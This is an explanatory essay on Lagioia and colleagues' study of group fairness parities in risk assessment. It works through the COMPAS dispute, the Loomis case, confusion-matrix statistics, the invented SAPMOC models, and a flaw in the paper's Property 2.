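# Francesca Lagioia on algorithmic fairness, group parities and the COMPAS debate

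## The COMPAS dispute and the three steps of a risk-based decision

Courts, jails and probation offices across the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), one of the most common, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, sells it. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and both sides based their arguments on the same records from one Florida county.

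In *Algorithmic fairness through group parities?*, Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022) use that dispute to ask more broadly whether a predictive tool is unfair whenever its statistics differ between groups. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor are legal scholars at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute in Florence, and Riccardo Rovatti is an engineer at Bologna. Lagioia and Sartor (2021) had already discussed the tool and its inequities for Italian readers in *Il sistema COMPAS*, published in a volume of lectures on the law of artificial intelligence.

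### Scoring, classifying, deciding

Most analyses of fairness in machine learning, the three authors complain, treat a decision as a single event. They divide it into three steps.

The first step is scoring. A model, usually built by a learning algorithm from past cases, estimates the probability that, for example, a patient has a disease, a card payment is fraudulent, or an offender will commit another crime. For reoffending, the training examples pair each past offender's record and traits with what that offender did after release. The score is an estimate of a fact and should be judged by its accuracy.

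The next step is classification, which Lagioia and colleagues call "constitutive rather than descriptive". A patient becomes "high-risk" when a hospital decides where high risk begins, and the hospital sets that threshold based on what it will do with the patients above it. In their example, the hospital sends every high-risk patient for further tests. It counts anyone with more than a 20% chance of the disease as high-risk, because missing a disease is so harmful. A card company blocks the cards involved in high-risk transactions, but it sets a higher threshold, an 85% chance of fraud, because blocking an innocent customer's card loses goodwill.

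Let M be the harm of missing a true case and F the harm of a false alarm. If someone has probability p of being a true case, flagging them is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above F / (F + M). A 20% threshold therefore suits a hospital that considers a missed disease four times as bad as a needless test. An 85% threshold suits a card company that considers a wrongly blocked card between five and six times as bad as a missed fraud. A better model would not settle either ratio, because both are value judgments.

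In the last step, a person or a computer selects an action. A physician may consider a suggested diagnosis and choose another treatment, and a judge may weigh a risk score against everything else in the file. A rule may also tie the action directly to the label, as when a bank's computer rejects every loan applicant classified as high-risk.

Dividing the decision into three steps helps show where people disagree. Two people can accept the same score as accurate but disagree about the threshold, or about what should happen to those above it.

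### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which staff answer from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Lagioia and colleagues describe these answers as feeding the risk scores, and put the number of input features at about 130. The company, equivant, disputed the same assumption in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article. It said that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions measure needs, such as treatment or housing, that play no part in the prediction. Severson's (2026) *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* is consistent with this. It counts 43 separate scales, each drawing on its own subset of items; the scale for violent reoffending uses five inputs, including current age and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published which variables enter each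 risk scale but keeps their weights secret.

For each scale, the software computes a raw score and converts it into a decile by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. A COMPAS score of 8 is therefore a rank, and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though Severson notes that jurisdictions can set different cut-offs. In the authors' scheme, the decile belongs to the first step and the band to the second, while the third step is up to a judge or another official.

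In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how far a judge may rely on a COMPAS score. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of extended supervision.

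Loomis appealed on three grounds, all under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

- **Accuracy.** A defendant has a right to a sentence that rests on accurate information, and Loomis could not check COMPAS because its formula is a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, could dispute the scores in it, and could verify the 21 questions and answers it listed, largely about his criminal history. That covers errors in the inputs. It does not cover errors in the weights, which the court conceded he could not examine.
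- **Individual treatment.** Loomis argued that a score derived from group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence in which the score was the determinative factor would raise due process problems. As one factor among several, it held, the score gives a judge fuller information.
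- **Gender.** COMPAS takes gender into account, though the parties could not agree on how. The court found that this promotes accuracy, because men reoffend at higher rates than women and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not rule on one.

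The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, nor treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

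Lagioia and colleagues list racial bias among Loomis's grounds of appeal, but the court's opinion does not. The court discussed race in its review of research on COMPAS, where it cited ProPublica's findings, published seven weeks earlier, and noted that Northpointe disputed them. It left open whether the tool was racially biased, and required only that sentencing reports caution that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

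### ProPublica's count

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made the charge of racial bias in *Machine Bias*. ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method and the figures. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because Broward uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant until trial. Lagioia and colleagues describe COMPAS as an aid to parole and probation decisions, where errors on each side of the threshold have different consequences than they do in pretrial decisions.

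The reporters then searched public records for new arrests within two years. In the figures below, "reoffending" means such an arrest, whether or not it led to a conviction, so crimes that never led to an arrest are not counted. COMPAS has three risk bands, but counting errors requires two classes, so the reporters also had to choose a threshold. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

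A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people into four cells by prediction and outcome. "Positive" means that the tool predicted reoffending, here by a medium or high score. People with such a score are true positives if they reoffended and false positives if they did not. People with a low score are true negatives if they did not reoffend and false negatives if they did. ProPublica had 7,214 defendants for this part of the analysis, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

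| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Every statistic in the dispute is a ratio of these counts. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but received a positive prediction, out of all who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend but received a negative prediction, out of all who did. The positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that proved right, and the negative predictive value is the same for negative predictions.

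| | Formula | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / total | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 990 / 1,522 = 65% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71% |

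ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk. Both kinds of error disadvantaged black defendants. The reporters also ran a regression controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending, and found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score.

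The size of the gap depends on the threshold. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The absolute difference shrank, but the ratio rose from about two to about three.

A false positive here is also not the same as a person wrongly held in jail. Some of the 805 had medium scores, and a judge still had to decide what to do with them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, says it is unclear how much judges rely on the scores when setting bail, though he cites work by Bo Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between score bands. If that is right, the labels themselves have some influence at the third step.

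### Northpointe's reply and an error in the data

Northpointe's researchers answered later in 2016 that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and had looked at the wrong ratios. An official who sees a score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with that label do. The groups were close on this measure. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, while 65% and 71% of those with a low-risk label did not. The company took this as evidence of predictive parity, meaning equal predictive values across groups at a given threshold. The values are similar but not equal, and the six-point gap for low-risk labels is not trivial.

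ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same false positives but divided them by different totals. ProPublica objected that the 805 black false positives made up 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the ground that they made up 37% of the black defendants labelled higher-risk, compared with 41% for white defendants. The paper's first invented model, SAPMOC I, isolates the reason these two measures diverge when base rates differ.

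Northpointe also argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Accuracy is often measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC requires no threshold, so it applies only to the first step. ProPublica reports that an earlier Northpointe study measured concordance, which is closely related to the AUC, at 69% for white defendants and 67% for black defendants. ProPublica's own analysis found 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants. The two sides therefore hardly disagreed about ranking people within each group. Both sets of figures are below 0.70, which Northpointe itself had cited as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

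The company's position also had outside support. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

None of these early critics noticed a mistake in the data. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did the study independently of his work there, found it by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two years of follow-up. The reporters dropped people assessed after that date if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

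The correction does not change ProPublica's main finding. The 998 people wrongly kept in the file were all reoffenders, so the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, stays the same. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 had almost the same mix of low and higher scores as the other reoffenders. It stays at 28% for black defendants and rises from 48% to 49% for white defendants.

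The predictive values change much more. With the corrected data, the base rates fall to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. About half of the white defendants labelled higher-risk therefore did not reoffend within two years. The negative predictive values rise to 73% and 78%. Lagioia and colleagues, writing three years after Barenstein, still quote the uncorrected figures. Their argument does not depend on those figures, because the gap in base rates remains and their own models use invented numbers.

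## SAPMOC I, a one-feature model that passes some fairness tests and fails others

COMPAS is hard to argue about because its weights are secret and nobody knows how much judges rely on it. Lagioia and colleagues therefore invented SAPMOC I (COMPAS spelled backwards), a fully transparent tool that predicts reoffending only from whether the defendant has a criminal record. They also specify how often people with and without a record reoffend, so a reader can work out every statistic by hand and see where each difference between groups comes from.

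### Two groups and one rule

The population is 1,500 Blue defendants and 1,500 Green defendants. Of these, 1,000 Blues and 500 Greens have a criminal record. In both groups, 80% of people with a record reoffend, as do 20% of people without one. The tool gives a score of 800 to everyone with a record and 200 to everyone else. It classifies people with an 800 as likely reoffenders, and they do not get probation.

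All 1,000 Blues with a record receive a positive prediction. Of these, 800 reoffend (true positives) and 200 do not (false positives). All 500 Blues without a record receive a negative prediction. Of these, 100 reoffend (false negatives) and 400 do not (true negatives). The same steps give the Green column.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 800 | 400 |
| False positives (FP) | 200 | 100 |
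| False negatives (FN) | 100 | 200 |
| True negatives (TN) | 400 | 800 |
| Base rate | 900 / 1,500 = 60% | 600 / 1,500 = 40% |

A group parity is any standard that requires a given statistic of the confusion matrix to be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. Treatment equality requires the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, so that neither group gets more than its share of the harmful kind of mistake. Lagioia and colleagues call predictive parity, the standard Northpointe relied on, "calibration".

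| Statistic | Formula | Blue | Green | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | (TP + FP) / total | 67% | 33% | No |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 33% | 11% | No |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 11% | 33% | No |
| False positives per false negative | FP / FN | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
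| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / total | 80% | 80% | Yes |

SAPMOC I reproduces the COMPAS dispute on a small scale. It applies one rule to everybody, and the groups differ on ProPublica's measures but not on Northpointe's. The false positive rate is three times as high for Blues for two reasons. Twice as many Blues have a record, which gives them twice as many false positives, and only 600 Blues do not reoffend, against 900 people in the other group.

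Lagioia and colleagues call the tool "apparently unbiased", and it is unbiased in the sense that it treats equal records equally, but its unequal error rates still have consequences. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered a rule that gives people rated high-risk a harsher penalty and everyone else a milder one. Under this rule, the average gap in punishment between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In SAPMOC I, the chance of losing probation among people who would not have reoffended is one in three for Blues and one in nine for Greens.

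The model also removes the difference between calibration and predictive parity, which matters for real tools. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same probability of reoffending, whatever their group. As Chouldechova points out, a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because everyone above the threshold is pooled together and one group may have more of its members near the top of the range. Calibration guarantees predictive parity in SAPMOC I because the model has only two scores and so doesn't pool different scores together, but this guarantee doesn't hold for COMPAS, which has ten.

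It is less clear how far the lesson carries over to COMPAS. In SAPMOC I the gap in false positive rates disappears among people with the same record, because every non-reoffender with a record is a false positive and every non-reoffender without one is a true negative, whether Blue or Green. Chouldechova ran a comparable test on the Broward County defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, gender, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap does not prove bias, since those controls may miss other relevant differences between the defendants. But SAPMOC I shows only that unequal error rates can arise without bias, which does not establish that those of COMPAS did.

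### The price of statistical parity

If a legislature wanted the Blues to have the same share of positive predictions as the Greens, 33%, the tool would have to treat 500 of the 1,000 Blues with a record as if they had none. Lagioia and colleagues note that this would reduce accuracy, and the size of the drop can be calculated from their figures. The tool cannot distinguish among people with a record, so about 400 of the 500 it reclassifies will reoffend and 100 will not. The Blue matrix becomes 400 true positives, 100 false positives, 500 false negatives and 500 true negatives. Total errors across both groups rise from 600 to 900, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

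Raising the Greens to 67% instead means giving positive predictions to 500 Greens without a record, of whom 400 will not reoffend, and total errors again come to 900. Each reclassified person's chance of being misclassified rises from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6 errors on average. Closing the gap takes 500 reclassifications however the legislature divides them between the groups.

The change does not equalize the error rates either. After the 500 Blues are reclassified, the Blue false positive rate is 17%, still above the Greens' 11%, and the tool misses 56% of Blue reoffenders and 33% of Green ones. Lagioia and colleagues also object that the reclassified Blues would have received a positive prediction had they been Green.

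Few writers on risk assessment defend statistical parity for predicting crime. Chouldechova sets it aside because she finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though she considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where a law may require equal proportions.

### Two general properties, one of them false

Lagioia and colleagues then make general claims about confusion matrices. They consider ratios whose numerator and denominator are each a sum of some of the four cells. Every statistic in the table above is a ratio of this kind.

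Their Property 1 is that if such a ratio has the same value in both groups, it has that value in the whole population too. They checked this with algebra software, one ratio at a time, but it can be proved in one line. If the ratio a/b equals r in each group, then a = r × b for the Blues and for the Greens, and adding the two equations gives a = r × b for everyone. In SAPMOC I, the positive predictive value is 80% for Blues (800/1,000), for Greens (400/500) and for the whole population (1,200/1,500).

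Property 1 is true, but it places no limit on how far apart the base rates can be. Lagioia and colleagues then write that when groups have different statistics, satisfying one parity means failing others, but Property 1 does not support this claim.

Property 2 is much stronger. Lagioia and colleagues call two parities independent unless each guarantees the other. They claim that if a tool satisfies any two independent parities, each group's confusion matrix must be a scaled copy of the population's. If Blues were half the population, for example, they would have half of the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The groups' base rates would then have to be equal, and every other parity would hold.

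SAPMOC I is a counterexample to Property 2. It satisfies equality of positive predictive values and equality of negative predictive values. These are independent, because one can hold without the other. When the 500 Blues change class, the positive predictive value stays at 80% in both groups, but the negative predictive value falls to 50% for Blues and stays at 80% for Greens. The whole population has 1,200 true positives, 300 false positives, 300 false negatives and 1,200 true negatives. By Property 2, the Blues should have half of each, or 600, 150, 150 and 600, but they have 800, 200, 100 and 400.

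Lagioia and colleagues first introduce "calibration" as a single parity that covers both predictive values, but their formal definition takes one ratio at a time. Someone might defend the property by relying on the first description, but that defence does not answer a second counterexample from the reclassified population, where both groups have 33% positive predictions and a positive predictive value of 80%. The tool therefore satisfies statistical parity and one half of predictive parity, while the base rates remain 60% and 40%.

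The mistake is in the appendix, in a proof based on counting equations. The population totals are fixed, and the ten unknowns are the eight group cells and the two group sizes. The cells must add up to the group sizes, and the groups to the population, which gives six independent equations. The two parities give four more, one for each parity in each group. Ten equations in ten unknowns would leave a single solution, and the scaled copy is a solution, so it would be the only one.

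But the Green equations are redundant. Once the Blue ratio equals the population's ratio, subtracting the Blues from the population leaves a Green group with the same ratio. Only eight of the ten equations are independent, so two quantities remain free, or one if the size of the Blue group is given. Counting all ten as independent would also imply that the two parities determine the number of Blues, but a Blue group that is a scaled copy of the population satisfies all ten equations at any size.

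The free quantity in SAPMOC I is k, the number of Blues with a record. There are 1,500 Blues, and 1,500 people in the whole population have a record. For any k from 0 to 1,500, both predictive values are 80% wherever they are defined. Property 2 holds only if k = 750, but in the model k = 1,000.

Other published work reaches similar conclusions. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, notes that a tool can satisfy both statistical parity and equal positive predictive values for groups with different base rates. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common parities, including treatment equality, and proved that any two of them can hold together when base rates are unequal. They count a pair as possible only if the cells of the confusion matrices can vary over a real range, for a real range of base rates, which excludes trivial solutions such as predicting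 the same thing for everyone. Like *FACT* (2020), they express each parity as an equation in those cells, as the appendix should have done.

Lagioia and colleagues published their article in a numbered issue of *AI & Society* in 2023, and no correction appears to have followed. The error affects more than the appendix, because they later present separate thresholds for each group as a way to avoid the uniformity that Property 2 supposedly requires.

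### What unequal base rates do rule out

Replacing "any two" with "any three" would not fix Property 2. SAPMOC I already satisfies three parities, because overall accuracy is also equal across groups. Accuracy is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by the shares of positive and negative predictions, so when both values are 80%, accuracy is 80% whatever the weights. Defrance and De Bie found five combinations of three parities that are possible with unequal base rates, so compatibility depends on which parities are combined.

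Chouldechova identified a combination that does conflict, and it is the one at issue in the COMPAS dispute. Let p be a group's base rate, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

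FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a tool that produces no false positives, with perfect prediction as the extreme case, because the middle factor is then zero.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
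| Blues | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 33% |
| Greens | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 11% |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |

The formula holds for any confusion matrix, so its match with ProPublica's counts is no evidence about COMPAS. But its factors show how the false positive rate for black defendants comes to be 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6, and the tool's higher catch rate for black reoffenders contributes 1.4. The slightly higher predictive value for black defendants reduces the gap, with a factor of 0.85. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, black defendants would still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high.

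Chouldechova calculated the effect of one possible trade-off. If the black false positive rate were lowered to the white one, with the positive predictive value held at the white figure of 59%, the tool would miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, and found that even small differences between them allow a wide range of error rates.

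Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that applies to scores directly, without a threshold. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 80% of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 reoffend. People who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

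In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of reoffenders. Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1.

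SAPMOC I illustrates this if we convert its scores to the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The scores then add up to 900 for the Blues and 600 for the Greens, which matches the number of reoffenders in each group. Non-reoffenders average 0.40 among Blues and 0.27 among Greens, and reoffenders average 0.73 and 0.60. Blues have the higher average in both comparisons, although every score is accurate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. They took no position on which condition to give up.

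Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version of the "any two" claim for three bundles of parities. Independence requires the same distribution of scores in both groups. Separation requires this among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders separately. Sufficiency requires that a given score carry the same probability of reoffending in both groups. When base rates are unequal, no score that is both informative and imperfect can satisfy any two of these. For a yes-or-no prediction, independence involves one ratio (statistical parity), separation two (the error rates) and sufficiency two (the predictive values), so any two bundles involve at least three ratios. SAPMOC I's two equal predictive values make up only one bundle, sufficiency.

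Their main theorem is that when two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy every item on a finite list of fairness criteria and still violate some criterion that is not on the list, even if the base rates are equal. This is because their framework allows a criterion to compare the groups on almost any function of the data. Every difference between groups is therefore treated as potential unfairness, the assumption that Lagioia and colleagues question.

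Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, work through one of these conflicts in detail in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Equalized odds, another name for separation in a yes-or-no prediction, requires groups to have equal false positive rates (FPR) and equal true positive rates (TPR, the share of true cases that the tool catches). A group's share of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Under equalized odds, the shares of two groups therefore differ by the gap in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Statistical parity requires these shares to be equal, so both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, which would make the tool no better than random guessing.

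Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants it expects to repay, so a positive prediction benefits the applicant. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The bank can satisfy both standards by preselecting 30% of each group at random. If it uses a tool that correctly selects 70% of good payers and wrongly selects 30% of bad ones in each group, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. It can instead preselect 30% of each group, including 70% of each group's good payers, but then the false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

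By the same formula, the better a tool distinguishes reoffenders from other people, the wider the gap between the groups' selection rates. With base rates of 60% and 40%, as in SAPMOC I, a tool that flagged 80% of reoffenders and 20% of other people in each group would flag 56% of Blues and 44% of Greens. A perfect tool would flag 60% and 40%.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted this conflict in 2016. Bargh and colleagues are mainly concerned with auditors, who often do not know the true outcomes and so can check only statistical parity. They cite a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that recommends this check for risk profiling and does not mention error rates. But a tool can have equal error rates when its selection rates differ between groups, or a large gap in error rates when its selection rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors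 check whether base rates differ, or at least estimate how likely a difference is, before drawing conclusions from selection rates.

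## SAPMOC II and what moving the threshold does

SAPMOC I has only two scores, so it has only one sensible threshold. Most real tools score people along a scale, and someone has to decide where on it high risk begins. Lagioia and colleagues therefore built a second model, SAPMOC II, whose scores run from 0 to 1. They assume the score depends on several facts about a defendant, such as age and number of convictions, but they leave out the formula and specify only how the scores are distributed.

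### Score distributions and the error curve

The groups have the same sizes and base rates as before, with 900 reoffenders among the Blues and 600 among the Greens. In each group, reoffenders mostly have high scores and everyone else mostly has low ones, but the two distributions overlap, so every useful threshold produces mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and adds false negatives.

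A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the false negative rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. With a threshold of 0, the tool flags everyone, so the false positive rate is 100% and the false negative rate is 0%. With a threshold of 1, it flags nobody, so the rates are reversed. A better scoring method has a curve closer to the corner where both rates are zero.

The area under this curve measures how well the scores rank people. If the threshold is set at a non-reoffender's score, the false negative rate is the chance that a random reoffender scores lower. Averaging this chance over all non-reoffenders gives the area under the curve, which equals 1 minus the usual AUC. This area is 0 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In SAPMOC II the Blue and Green curves are mirror images with equal areas, and Lagioia and colleagues conclude that the scoring is, in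 principle, equally accurate for both groups. COMPAS scores similarly rank people about equally well among black defendants and among white defendants.

Equal areas do not guarantee that a score means the same thing in both groups. Subtracting 0.1 from every Green score would leave the Greens in the same order and their curve unchanged, but a Green score of 0.6 would now indicate the risk that 0.7 did before. Equal areas also do not guarantee equal error rates at a given threshold, because curves of different shapes can enclose the same area.

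### Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.77

With a threshold of 0.5, SAPMOC II has the same confusion matrices as SAPMOC I. Lagioia and colleagues then suppose that a policymaker finds the Blue false positive rate of 33% too high and wants to lower it to the Greens' 11%. This requires a threshold of 0.77, which they apply to both groups. They report only the resulting error rates, but multiplying those by the number of reoffenders and non-reoffenders in each group gives approximate head counts.

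| | Blue at 0.5 | Blue at 0.77 | Green at 0.5 | Green at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 11% | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| True positives | 800 | 468 | 400 | 210 |
| False positives | 200 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| False negatives | 100 | 432 | 200 | 390 |
| True negatives | 400 | 533 | 800 | 900 |
| Predicted reoffenders | 1,000 | 535 | 500 | 210 |
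| Positive predictive value | 80% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 55% | 80% | 70% |

Total errors rise from 600 to about 890, and accuracy falls from 80% to about 70%. The higher threshold produces about 233 fewer false positives but misses about 522 more reoffenders, or 2.2 for each false positive avoided. Raising the threshold is an improvement only for someone who considers a wrongful denial of probation at least 2.2 times as bad as a missed reoffender. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is instead between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By the formula F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a false positive and M the harm of a missed reoffender, those estimates would put the threshold at a 28% chance of reoffending or lower.

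The gap between the groups' false positive rates halves, from 22 percentage points to 11. The Green rate falls too, because the same higher threshold applies to the Greens.

### Calibration without predictive parity

Lagioia and colleagues write that SAPMOC II satisfies "calibration" when both groups have the same threshold. This is true at 0.5, where the positive and negative predictive values are 80% in both groups. But a common threshold does not guarantee predictive parity. At 0.77, the positive predictive value is 88% for Blues and 100% for Greens, and the negative predictive values also differ.

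The confusion comes from using one word for two standards. Calibration of scores belongs to the first step of a decision, before anyone sets a threshold, while predictive parity belongs to the second and depends on where the threshold is. Suppose that in both groups 60% of people who score 0.6 reoffend, as do 90% of those who score 0.9. If 100 Blues score 0.6 and 300 score 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 gives a positive predictive value of 82.5% for Blues. If 300 Greens score 0.6 and 100 score 0.9, theirs is 67.5%, so predictive parity fails even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

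COMPAS comes close to meeting both standards, though not at every threshold. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of white and 61% of black Broward County defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again. Chouldechova also found the scores approximately calibrated by race, but predictive parity held only when the low-risk band extended to a score of 4 or higher.

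SAPMOC II's scores are probably not calibrated. Above 0.77 there are about 67 Blues who do not reoffend and no Greens who do not. If the scores were calibrated, some Greens with the same scores as those 67 Blues would also not reoffend, unless hardly any Greens had such scores, and there is no sign of that in the model. If the scores are not calibrated, the predictive parity at 0.5 would result from the numbers the authors chose.

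Calibration is also a weak safeguard against deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and applies a 30% risk threshold to everyone. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The official uses arrest records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is accurate on average, but only black defendants are detained. The error curves would reveal this, because the scores for white defendants would rank them no better than chance.

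### A separate threshold for each group

Lagioia and colleagues propose that a policymaker choose a separate threshold for each group instead of a common one. Using the figures from the 0.77 example, setting the Blue threshold at 0.77 and leaving the Green threshold at 0.5 achieves one parity, since both groups then have a false positive rate of 11%. The tool still misses 48% of Blue reoffenders and 33% of Green ones, and makes about 800 errors in total.

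Other statistics can be equalized in the same way. Lagioia and colleagues use the share of reoffenders that the tool identifies, which they call equal opportunity. In SAPMOC II no common threshold equalizes this share, apart from the useless extremes of 0 and 1. But for any share a policymaker chooses, one Blue threshold and one Green threshold produce it. Plotting every pair that meets the standard, with the Blue threshold on one axis and the Green threshold on the other, gives what they call a satisfaction curve.

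Where the satisfaction curves for two standards cross, a single pair of thresholds meets both. Lagioia and colleagues mark three crossings:

- **Point A** has equal positive predictive values and equal shares of reoffenders caught.
- **Point B** has equal positive predictive values and equal false positive rates.
- **Point C** has equal shares of reoffenders caught and equal false positive rates.

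(The sentence introducing their diagram lists the false negative rate instead of the false positive rate. That must be a slip, since equal false negative rates are the same thing as equal shares of reoffenders caught.)

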